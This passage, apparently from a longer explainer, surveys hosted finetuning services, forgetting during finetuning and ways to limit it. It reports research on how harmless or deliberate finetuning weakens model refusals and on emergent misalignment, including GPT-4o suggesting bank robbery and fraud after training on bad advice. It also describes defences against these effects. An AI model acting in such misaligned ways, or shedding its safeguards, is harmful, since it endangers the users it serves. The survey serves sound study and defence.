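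Customers use their own Python program to choose the examples, define the loss and decide when to update the weights, while Thinking Machines allocates the GPUs and saves the checkpoints. The law firm could score each draft with a grader on its own computer and use Tinker only for the training. An ordinary upload service would limit the firm to the provider's built-in graders and losses.

In July 2026 the company added a model of its own. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) describes a model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active on each token, pretrained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Pretraining took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, far more than any downstream user in the examples so far could afford. Thinking Machines says Inkling is not the strongest model available and presents it as a starting point for customisation. A smaller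 version with 276 billion parameters followed two weeks later, and *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) reports that its performance is comparable.

During post-training, the developer trained Inkling in several harnesses and varied the tools at random so that the model would depend less on any one setup. This addresses the problem Breunig describes, before a customer has to deal with it.

As a demonstration, Thinking Machines asked Inkling to finetune itself to never use the letter "e". The company chose this task because prompting alone can't do it reliably. Inkling wrote the test and the training data, then ran the job through Tinker. The demonstration shows that a simple finetuning job can now require little work from a person.

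Tinker also lets a developer offer finetuning before publishing any weights. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a model on 5 November that customers could finetune on Tinker straight away. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety tests were complete, and to let customers download their own finetuned checkpoints at the same time.

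### Downloadable weights, before and after post-training

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can choose the training method, run the result on private machines and keep it indefinitely. The developer can't take back the downloaded weights, although a licence may restrict their use.

Developers usually release post-trained weights without the training data. Willison notes that Inkling has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and quotes a description of its training data that mentions little more than public internet content and third-party datasets. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) adds that the final training phase used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Downstream users can't search unreleased data for test questions. They also can't remove the examples that caused an unwanted behaviour and repeat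 the training, so they have to train against the behaviour instead.

Base weights avoid much of this because the user decides on the manner, the refusals and the conversation format. Several developers have published them:

- Meta, for Llama 3.1
- Mistral AI, for the model behind Zephyr
- Z.ai, for GLM-4.5-Air
- the Allen Institute for AI, for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3
- Hugging Face, for SmolLM2.

A developer that publishes the base version of one model might not do so for the next, so users have to check each release.

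The drawback is that the user then has to do the post-training. Chang and colleagues at Amazon used 9 million examples to turn the GLM-4.5-Air base model into an assistant, while the law firm has 2,500 letters. A base model trained on those letters might write a passable letter, but it would probably be a poor general assistant with no consistent policy on harmful requests. The firm should almost certainly start from post-trained weights. A base model makes more sense for the hospital, which needs to train it on ten million specialised clinical notes before teaching it what form its answers should take.

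Even base weights reflect choices that the user can't undo. For example, the Allen Institute included instructions and written-out reasoning in Olmo 3's mid-training data. It published those data, but users of most other base models can only guess how much such training took place.

### Amazon Nova Forge

Amazon sells access to earlier stages of its Nova models through a service called Nova Forge. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced the service's general availability on 2 December 2025 (*Amazon Nova Forge*, 2025). Customers can start from a pretraining, mid-training or post-training checkpoint and mix their own data with data that Amazon has selected.

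AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* argues that supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning come too late to give a model deep knowledge of a new field. Continued pretraining on a company's own data comes earlier, but often makes the model lose its general skills. Mixing some of Amazon's data into every batch is meant to preserve those skills by training them alongside the new material.

A customer chooses a checkpoint, uploads its own data and selects Amazon's datasets by subject. It trains the model on Amazon's machines and can add reinforcement learning that uses scores from its own systems. A chemistry company, for example, could connect the software it uses to rate molecules, and a robotics company could connect a simulation that penalises collisions. The customer then imports the finished model into Amazon Bedrock, where it runs as a private model.

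Liu, Neubig and Xiong's mid-training experiments on small models give the argument some independent support, but they can't show how much a Nova customer would gain.

Nova Forge only makes sense for companies with a lot of text. If the law firm's 2,500 letters average 1,000 tokens, they contain 2.5 million tokens. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens. To supply a fifth of a run that size, the firm would need 20 billion tokens, or 8,000 times as many as it has.

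*AWS re:Invent 2025*, a written summary of a talk at Amazon's annual cloud conference, describes a Nova Forge model that Reddit uses for content moderation. Rosa Català of Reddit claimed that precision improved by 26 percentage points and that missed threats fell by 25 percent. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, so a 26-point gain means 26 fewer false alarms in every 100 flags. If the old system missed 20 threats out of 100, the new one would miss 15.

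These figures are Reddit's own and were presented at its supplier's event. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from starting with an early checkpoint, because ordinary finetuning on Reddit's data might have produced much of the same gain. To find out, Reddit would have to train a finished Nova model on the same data and compare the two.

AWS calls Nova Forge's approach "open training" in its user guide, *Amazon Nova Forge*, but access requires a subscription and training takes place on Amazon's cloud. Olmo 3 is much more open, because anyone can download its data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Nova Forge is more convenient, though, since a company that starts from an early Olmo checkpoint has to find the chips and run all the later training stages itself.

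### Checks on customers' data and models

A company that hosts finetuning can check the training data, test the finished model and monitor its use. In March 2025, Microsoft described how its Azure cloud service does the first two. Azure scans the training data automatically, and the job fails if the scan finds harmful content above a set severity. The customer isn't charged for the failed job and receives a list of the categories involved, such as violence or self-harm. If training succeeds, Azure tests the new model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

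OpenAI also scans training files, and its decisions are hard for customers to check. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer describes a file that OpenAI rejected as unsafe for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models but accepted for GPT-3.5. The customer had run every entry through OpenAI's public moderation model at a very strict setting, and none were flagged. The rejection may still have been correct, because OpenAI's rejection message also covers files that try to make a model produce prohibited output, and a collection of examples could do this even if each one looked harmless. But the customer had no way to tell which examples caused the rejection.

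Another customer reported that a GPT-4.1 mini finetuning job kept failing during a moderation test whose name included "refusals". OpenAI therefore seems to test finetuned models too, probably to see whether they still decline dangerous requests.

Nova Forge's toolkit can train a model to follow Amazon's responsible AI guidelines and filter its answers afterwards. It also gives customers more control by letting them adjust the settings for sensitive content. A content moderation model needs this flexibility because it has to classify abuse that a public assistant might refuse to discuss.

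Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that hosted finetuning is a useful intermediate step between letting people query a model and publishing its weights. It acknowledges that finetuning allows worse misuse than queries alone, but says the provider can still monitor customers, maintain safeguards and revoke access. The provider loses these controls once a customer downloads the weights, as Crusoe's customers can.

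Developers can't recall published weights, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that finetuning can bypass the safeguards built into them, so a developer has to do its main checks before release. Thinking Machines had four outside organisations test Inkling, including FAR.AI, which covered weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research, which covered scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also finetuned Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested what help they could give with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It concluded that these versions added no material risk beyond that of open models already available.

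This test was realistic because anyone who wants to misuse an open model can finetune it the same way. But the standard is relative, so each time a developer publishes a more dangerous open model, the next developer can release an equally dangerous one and still conclude that it has added no material risk.

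## What finetuning does to general abilities and safety behaviour

Someone determined to remove a model's refusals can usually do so by finetuning it. Finetuning can also unintentionally weaken refusals, instruction following and general knowledge. For example, the law firm could train a model on harmless tenancy letters and then find that it ignores word limits or answers a request it used to decline.

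### Why new training displaces old behaviour

Many of the weights that help a model write a tenancy letter also help it solve equations and refuse to forge a landlord's signature. The firm's training loss depends only on its 2,500 letters, so a step that makes the letters slightly more probable lowers the loss even if it also makes a refusal slightly less probable. The firm's run doesn't use the developer's refusal examples or reward models, which would have counted against that step.

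Researchers call the result forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) explains that a model drifts from its starting point because it now trains only on the finetuning data. That dataset is usually small, so the model also soon overfits, meaning its loss on held-out examples starts to rise.

A model with a single weight w can show the conflict between an old task and a new one. Suppose the loss on the old task is (w − 1)² and the loss on the new task is (w − 3)². Earlier training left w at 1. Finetuning moves it to 3, which reduces the new loss to 0 but raises the old loss from 0 to 4. A real model has billions of weights, so many different settings can handle the new task well. Some of them preserve far more of the old behaviour than others, but the loss on the new task doesn't distinguish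 between them.

### A penalty for drift

One remedy is to add a second term to the loss:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · D(θ, θ₀)

θ is the weights during training, θ₀ is the frozen starting weights, D measures how far the model has drifted, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the one-weight example, D can be (w − 1)². With λ at 1, the best value of w is 2, and both tasks have a loss of 1. With λ at 3, the best value is 1.5, which lowers the old task's loss to 0.25 but raises the new task's loss to 2.25.

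*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) uses KL divergence for D, as developers do in reinforcement learning from human feedback. It compares the two models' next-token probabilities on the finetuning examples, so the firm would need no extra data. With LoRA, the firm wouldn't need a second copy of the model either, because the training program can switch the adapter off and run the same text through the original weights.

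Other penalties act on the weights. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalises changes to the LoRA weights, using sample data to estimate which changes would most damage earlier abilities. This kept performance on the earlier tasks roughly 4 percentage points higher than ordinary LoRA did. Stronger penalties preserved more performance, but the model learned the new task less well or more slowly.

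### Replay

Replay means mixing general data into the finetuning set, so that the model keeps practising what it already knows. In the notation above, the loss becomes:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · L_general(θ)

The KL penalty compares the finetuned model with the original only on the firm's letters, so the model could stay close to the original there and still get worse at algebra. Replay data can include algebra, but replay protects only the abilities that someone thought to include examples of.

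*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls replay the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. It also reports Kotha and Liang's finding that replay can improve performance on the new task. In mid-training, specialised data with replay worked as well as up to 2.06 times as much specialised data without it. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) measured forgetting as the loss on general web text, and found that replay and introducing the specialised data earlier in training each reduced it significantly. Only the developer, or a customer with access to early checkpoints, can introduce the data earlier.

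Replay may also save time. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models with 6 million parameters on English and then Spanish, stopping each run at the same Spanish loss. A low learning rate in the Spanish stage preserved more English but needed more steps. With replay, the researchers could use a high learning rate and the models still kept their English. These models are about a thousand times smaller than the ones companies usually finetune, so the result is weak evidence at best that replay would save time at that scale.

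The data is hard to get because most developers publish little of theirs, though Amazon supplies some of its own to Nova Forge customers. A downstream user can instead use public chat data, or generate answers to public prompts with the starting model and train on those.

### Supervised finetuning against reinforcement learning

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained some copies with SFT and others with reinforcement learning, using GRPO. In the reinforcement learning runs, a correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored 0, with no penalty for drifting from the original model. They then tested the copies' earlier abilities on six benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction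 following and coding.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that SFT and reinforcement learning could each reach. Comparing a single run of each would have proved little, because gentler training preserves more of a model's earlier abilities but teaches it less. As the new skill improved, scores for earlier abilities hardly moved with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with SFT. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop. Repeating the chemistry SFT runs with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters gave better starting scores but the same trade-off.

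They attribute forgetting to how far the model's answers to the new task drift from what it would have said before, measured by KL divergence. They tested this on a tiny image network that had learned to recognise pictures of clothing and then had to name any even digit when shown an even one and any odd digit when shown an odd one. The KL divergence on the digits predicted how much the network forgot about clothing with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. In the language models the R² was 0.71. How far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 in the image network.

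Suppose the network is given a 4 and assigns 40 percent probability to "4", 10 percent to "0" and 50 percent to odd digits. Reinforcement learning rewards whichever correct answers the network already produces, so it tends to keep their original ratio and move towards 80 percent "4" and 20 percent "0". SFT with the label "0" for every even digit pushes the network towards 100 percent "0". Both outcomes are fully correct, but the first has a KL divergence of 0.69 from the starting probabilities and the second has 2.30.

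Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning ends at the correct solution closest to the starting model. Their proof measures closeness by KL divergence in one direction, while the best predictor of forgetting was KL divergence in the other direction. This difference probably matters little, because the direction used in the proof predicted forgetting in the image network almost as well, at 0.93.

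SFT can also cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning, as it did when the team gave the image network labels chosen to be correct and as close as possible to its existing answers. In the chemistry task, training a model only on its own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO, while a method that also used wrong answers, but took them from another model, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. How much a model forgets seems to depend mainly on whether it trains on its own answers.

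The law firm could therefore also ask the model for several drafts of each letter and train on the ones a lawyer approves, generating new drafts as the model changes. That would be laborious, and it could only reinforce letters the model can already write. Shenfeld and colleagues took their SFT answers from other models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o in the mathematics and chemistry tasks, and the firm's letters might be closer to the model's natural output than those answers were, or further away. The researchers also don't claim that their result holds for the largest models.

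### LoRA against full finetuning

LoRA limits how training can change the weights, so it should limit forgetting. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) tested this by training models on code and mathematics and then retesting their earlier abilities. Higher scores on the retests mean the model kept more of those abilities.

| Training | Full finetuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
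| Code, continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens | 0.545 | 0.617 |
| Code, instruction examples | 0.414 | 0.509 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining on 16 billion tokens (full) or 20 billion (LoRA) | 0.613 | 0.616 |
| Mathematics, instruction examples, 16 passes | 0.559 | 0.567 |

LoRA greatly reduced forgetting when the training data was code, but made almost no difference when it was mathematics. The mathematical text was mostly English sentences, which may explain why training on it did less damage even without LoRA. Forgetting generally got worse the longer training went on.

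LoRA also learned less, so it may have forgotten less only because it changed the model less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) checked this by comparing models that fitted the new task equally well, and LoRA still forgot less. But LoRA models trained at large learning rates forgot more than fully finetuned ones, at least in tests on RoBERTa, a small, older model that classifies text. That fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that a model can forget a lot even if its weights change only a little.

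### Teaching a model company documents and repairing the damage

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a 2025 experiment closer to what a business might attempt. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents and still followed instructions. It started from Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model from Alibaba, and tested the model with questions about the documents and with IFEval, the instruction-following test used for Olmo 3.

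| Model | Questions about company documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B as released | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat data | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after restoration | 41% | 83% |

The model learned the most about the company when trained on documents alone, but it lost almost half its instruction-following score. The chat data in the third row are a form of replay. The team didn't have access to Alibaba's training data, so it had Qwen3-8B answer public prompts from Tülu 3. Mixtures with at least 30 percent chat data preserved most of the model's ability to follow instructions, but no mixture preserved all of it. With LoRA, the model learned less about the company and still lost some of its assistant behaviour.

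The team restored that behaviour with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. The student was the model trained on documents, and the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B. The penalty for a token is:

log p_student(token) − log p_teacher(token)

If the student gives a word a probability of 50 percent and the teacher gives it 10 percent, the penalty is 1.61. If they agree, the penalty is zero. The student gets a score for each word, whereas GRPO gives one score to a whole answer. The prompts in this stage were unrelated to the company's documents, but the score on document questions still rose from 36 to 41 percent as instruction following recovered.

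Ordinary SFT on answers written by the original model is simpler than on-policy distillation, but it can make the model worse. Thinking Machines Lab tried a version of this by training Qwen3-32B on its own answers. This should have changed nothing, but the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The team suggests this may be because each batch is a slightly unrepresentative sample, so the first updates change the model a little, the stored answers no longer match what it would write, and the errors accumulate. On-policy distillation avoids this because the student writes new answers throughout training while the teacher stays fixed.

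Restoration involves generating new answers from the student to a set of prompts and running the teacher over each answer. This probably takes much less compute than repeating the developer's reinforcement learning. In a mathematics experiment, the Qwen team reported 1,800 GPU-hours for on-policy distillation and 17,920 for reinforcement learning, and distillation produced the better score. However, the company-documents result comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and from a company that sells training services. IFEval also measures only instruction following, so the recovered score doesn't show whether any lost refusals came back.

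### Base weights or post-trained weights

Thinking Machines Lab started from the post-trained Qwen3-8B because it already had useful skills such as instruction following and reasoning. Starting from a base model and leaving post-training until after the specialised material would avoid damaging assistant behaviour, since a base model has little of it to lose. But teaching those skills again on top of new knowledge takes a complicated set of training stages, often with private data and reward models that few companies outside the large laboratories have.

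Starting from post-trained weights may also reduce other kinds of forgetting. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites 2023 work in which general instruction training before specialisation reduced later forgetting. The same work found that forgetting grew as models went from 1 to 7 billion parameters, while Shenfeld and colleagues found that the trade-off did not change as models went from 3 to 14 billion. A user therefore can't count on a larger model to prevent forgetting.

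The amount of new material is probably the best guide. A short run on the law firm's letters at a low learning rate shouldn't change a post-trained model much. The hospital has enough clinical notes to cause the kind of damage that the company documents did to Qwen3-8B. The hospital could start from base weights and do full post-training, or start from post-trained weights and use replay and restoration.

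These choices overlap more than they used to. In its mathematics experiments, Thinking Machines Lab used the post-trained Qwen3-8B as a teacher for a student that started from the base version. The hospital could try the same thing after training a base model on its notes, if the developer had published both versions. The hospital's model would then also pick up the teacher's manner and habits of refusal, which may not suit a hospital.

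### Refusals after harmless finetuning

Finetuning can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the training data is harmless. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, finetuned two chat models for one pass on public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They sent the models harmful requests before and after finetuning and had GPT-4 judge the replies. The table gives the percentage of replies judged harmful.

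| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct, questions about images | 0.0 | 18.8 |

Both models still refused most harmful requests. The damage to safety was uneven, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the weaker areas. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

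Adding examples of refusals to Alpaca helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful responses fell from 31.8 percent to 21.8 percent with 250 examples, 19.7 percent with 500, and 22.1 percent with 1,000. All three figures are still about four times the original 5.5 percent.

One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, as later research summarised in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) found. A model normally continues the way it began, refusing after "I can't help" and helping after "Certainly". The law firm's letters all begin by helping, so training on them could make that opening more likely even when a request should be refused.

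### Tests of medical and financial models

The same problem appears in tests of models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a Llama-3.2-3B model finetuned on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The model's score on medical exam questions fell slightly, from 52.5 to 50.6 percent, but its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0 to 57.5 percent.

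The same work tested ways to repair the model by editing its weights directly. Task arithmetic, which adds a scaled difference between sets of weights, took 2.9 seconds and raised the refusal rate to 72.0 percent, with a medical score of 50.0. RESTA reached only 60.0 percent and lowered the medical score to 46.5. SafeMerge, which blends the weights layer by layer, did best and left medical accuracy almost unchanged. Calibration is essential, because in a separate run task arithmetic at full strength reduced refusals to 13.5 percent and the medical score to 20.7, worse than guessing among four options.

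*JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested models in Japanese conversations in which the user keeps pressing for an unsafe answer. Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 for safety and its medical version scored 4.50. At 32 billion parameters, the score fell further, from 6.40 to 4.85. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested clinical safety rather than refusals, using six measures that included handling contradictory information, following the order of events and treating demographic groups fairly. A medically finetuned version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on all six.

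*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several medical model families with their general-purpose counterparts. Safety got worse in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe and improved consistently in UltraMedical, while the effect in MedGemma depended on model size. This suggests that medical finetuning can preserve safety if the developer plans for it.

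*FinGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's average F1 on eight general safety benchmarks rose after it was trained to detect breaches of financial rules, from 79.2 to 81.0 for users' queries and from 79.6 to 82.4 for replies. But these benchmarks test whether a model can recognise unsafe text, which is similar to what FinGuard was trained to do. The results are therefore only weak evidence that a chat assistant would keep refusing harmful requests after finetuning.

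Single results of this kind call for some caution. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study by Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, argues that a sound estimate requires several finetuning runs, repeated answers and a range of settings. The law firm could reasonably test its model on a set of harmful requests before and after training, but it probably couldn't carry out all the steps the study calls for.

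### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found a larger change than the loss of some refusals in 2025. They finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on narrow bad behaviour produces bad behaviour much more widely.

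In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, slightly more so for the subtle kind, while training on correct answers didn't. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a user who needed money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

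Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning instead of SFT, by training o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Other researchers have produced it in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters.

The size of the effect varies. Kaczér and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad answers in four subjects, asked it 24 general questions, and used another model to judge the replies. Before finetuning, 0.08 percent of the replies were misaligned. Afterwards the figure was 4 percent for insecure code, 20 percent for medicine, 25 percent for law and 26 percent for security. Finetuning on matched correct answers resulted in between 0 and 1.3 percent. Most replies from the affected models were still not misaligned, so the problem is easy to miss in a quick trial.

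All these experiments used training sets deliberately filled with bad answers. A real set is more likely to contain some mistakes among mostly good examples. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but for code, three quarters of the answers had to be wrong. They also trained models on ordinary text written by people, and saw broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. If the law firm leaves a few letters based on repealed rules in its data, the model is much more likely to give bad legal advice than to become malicious.

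### Explanations for emergent misalignment

Forgetting safety training may partly explain broad misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues note that finetuning on harmless data can also cause some of it, though much less than bad data does, which is expected if finetuning itself weakens safety training. But Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, so it had no refusal training to forget. SFT on wrong answers still made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version.

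Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely to give bad car advice, so making the model more like that character lowers the loss on such advice, but also gives the model the character's other habits.

They looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. One component, which they named "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the activity of ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Because the team changed the component directly, this is better evidence than a correlation that the component affects misalignment.

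Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar components in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single component in an aligned model made as many as 62 percent of its answers misaligned. The team also searched a million web documents for text connected to these components and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

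The change may spread beyond car advice because general misalignment takes smaller weight changes than misalignment in one subject only and is more stable, according to Kaczér and colleagues' summary of work by Soligo and others. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also reports that the internal activity of separately trained models changes in nearly the same direction.

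However, the bad behaviour probably varies too much for a single villainous character to explain it. Wang and colleagues found that different datasets produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, with the code models more inclined to talk about control and the advice models more inclined to give harmful advice. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found that the effect varied from question to question. They could partly predict a model's alignment score on a question from its internal activity before the narrow finetuning.

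### What prevents or reverses it, and at what cost

Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences that a company offering finetuning could apply during training, including the KL penalty, a similar penalty on the model's internal activity, and replay with 5 percent extra general examples. Another defence is an inoculation prompt, in which the company tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant, so that the prompt accounts for the bad answers and training changes the weights less. Preventive steering does the same thing by adding an "evil" direction to the model's internal activity. The company removes the prompt or the direction after training.

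The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the four subjects. In the unusual arithmetic task, familiar symbols such as + and × have new meanings. The last column is from a separate experiment, in which a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on school mathematics by reinforcement learning. Its starting score was 66.3.

| Defence | Misaligned general replies | Incoherent general replies | Unusual arithmetic | School mathematics |
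|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 34.0% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 87.7% |
| Penalty on internal activity | 18.8% | 17.8% | 34.0% | Not tested |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 35.6% | 91.0% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 35.3% | 38.3% |
| Random general examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 33.9% | 91.3% |
| Selected general examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 35.7% | Not tested |

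The KL penalty worked well against misalignment, but it stopped the model from learning the unusual arithmetic at all, because the task required answers very different from the original model's and the penalty discourages such drift. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, where the model scored 44.6 percent with it and 41.6 percent without it, so the invented arithmetic task may overstate how much the penalty hinders learning. Preventive steering ruined the reinforcement learning run, and even a weaker setting left the model no better than when it started.

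Kaczér and colleagues recommend using examples selected from a large set of ordinary questions and answers. They scored each example by how much less probability deliberately misaligned models assigned to it than an aligned model did. They kept the examples with the largest gaps and removed refusals, which had been making the model's replies less coherent. Most of the figures come from single runs. The ranking of inoculation prompts may also depend on model size, because they worked much better on the 32-billion-parameter version.

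*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that, in a test on GPT-4.1, training examples built from a model's reports about itself countered emergent misalignment better than ordinary general examples or an inoculation prompt. But the prompt adds no training data, whereas making protective examples a third of the final set means adding one for every two original examples. Some defences also weaken with more training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that in one published test, a second pass through the data got around a penalty on misaligned components.

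A little more finetuning can largely reverse this kind of misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps, each with four examples of secure code. Misaligned replies fell to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5 percent. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't fully returned to normal after 180 steps, so a good score on the main test doesn't prove that the model has fully recovered.

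Finetuning can also change a model without affecting its test score. With only 5 percent bad data, the "toxic persona" component was already more active, while the rate of misaligned replies was still zero. Checking for this requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers of a hosted service don't have.

For the law firm, 5 percent extra data would be only about 125 general examples. But to select them the way Kaczér and colleagues did, the firm would first need several deliberately misaligned models to compare against. A company that hosts finetuning could do that work once and add the same examples to every customer's run.

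## Companies that post-train someone else's model, and developers that train for domains

The law firm trains a finished assistant to do one more job. Some companies instead start from another organisation's pretrained weights and repeat most of a developer's post-training, including the training that determines a model's manner and values. Developers also train some models for particular occupations. Cursor and Thomson Reuters have each published a technical report detailed enough to show how a downstream company does a developer's post-training work.

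### How Cursor made Composer 2

Cursor makes a code editor that lets programmers hand work to an AI agent. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the company's research team, describes how Cursor built its own coding model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active on each token. The team compared possible starting models on their knowledge of programming, how well they kept track of changing state, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and how efficiently they would run.

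Cursor then continued the next-token training of Kimi K2.5 on data that was mostly code. It trained mostly on texts of 32,000 tokens, then for a shorter period on texts of 256,000 tokens, and then did a short phase of SFT on coding tasks. Cursor counts the SFT as part of continued pretraining, though most of the writers discussed earlier would call it post-training.

The team tested whether this stage helps later training in a smaller experiment on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a coding model from Alibaba. They gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each through SFT and an identical reinforcement learning run. Copies that predicted code better before reinforcement learning reached higher rewards during it. Three copies of one small model aren't much evidence, but the result agrees with what Liu, Neubig and Xiong found about mid-training.

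In the reinforcement learning stage, the model attempted each task several times in a close imitation of a Cursor session, with the same kinds of tools that customers' agents use. Cursor ran a second copy of its servers to support this. It used a training method similar to Olmo 3's and updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. Because long jobs produce more text than the model can take in at once, the model also learned to summarize its progress and continue from the summary. The final score was applied to the summaries too, so the model became less likely to write ones that left out something important.

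Some rewards had little to do with whether the code worked. Cursor scored the model's coding style and communication, and penalised it for leaving items on its to-do lists unfinished. At times the model wrote long reasoning into code comments, or stopped using any tool except the terminal. The team watched for new bad habits like these and added rewards to correct them when necessary. Cursor also penalised effort, with each extra step adding a smaller penalty than the one before, so a wasted step lowered the reward more on a quick fix than on a job that took hundreds of steps.

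These rewards are meant to make a model pleasant to work with, and writers who define training stages by their purpose call training with this aim post-training. Here a downstream company used them to train a model for one profession.

### Composer's scores

Cursor ran the tests in the table with its own software. Figures in brackets are the scores that the other models' developers reported.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
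|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1 | 74.8 | 64.8 (77.3) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing reported bugs, it scored 8.6 points higher using Cursor's measurement of Kimi, or 0.7 points higher using Moonshot's.

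CursorBench's tasks come from Cursor engineers' working sessions. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and the median request is 390 characters. These tasks are probably closer to what programmers ask for. But Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor used the benchmark throughout training, so it isn't an independent check. The scores are good evidence that the model improved at the work Cursor wanted from it, but weaker evidence about programming in general.

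The next version, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi checkpoint. On a harder edition of CursorBench, it scored 63.2 and Composer 2 scored 52.2. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, this time an outside testing company, Artificial Analysis, also evaluated the model, ranking it third on its index of coding agents and second on cost per task.

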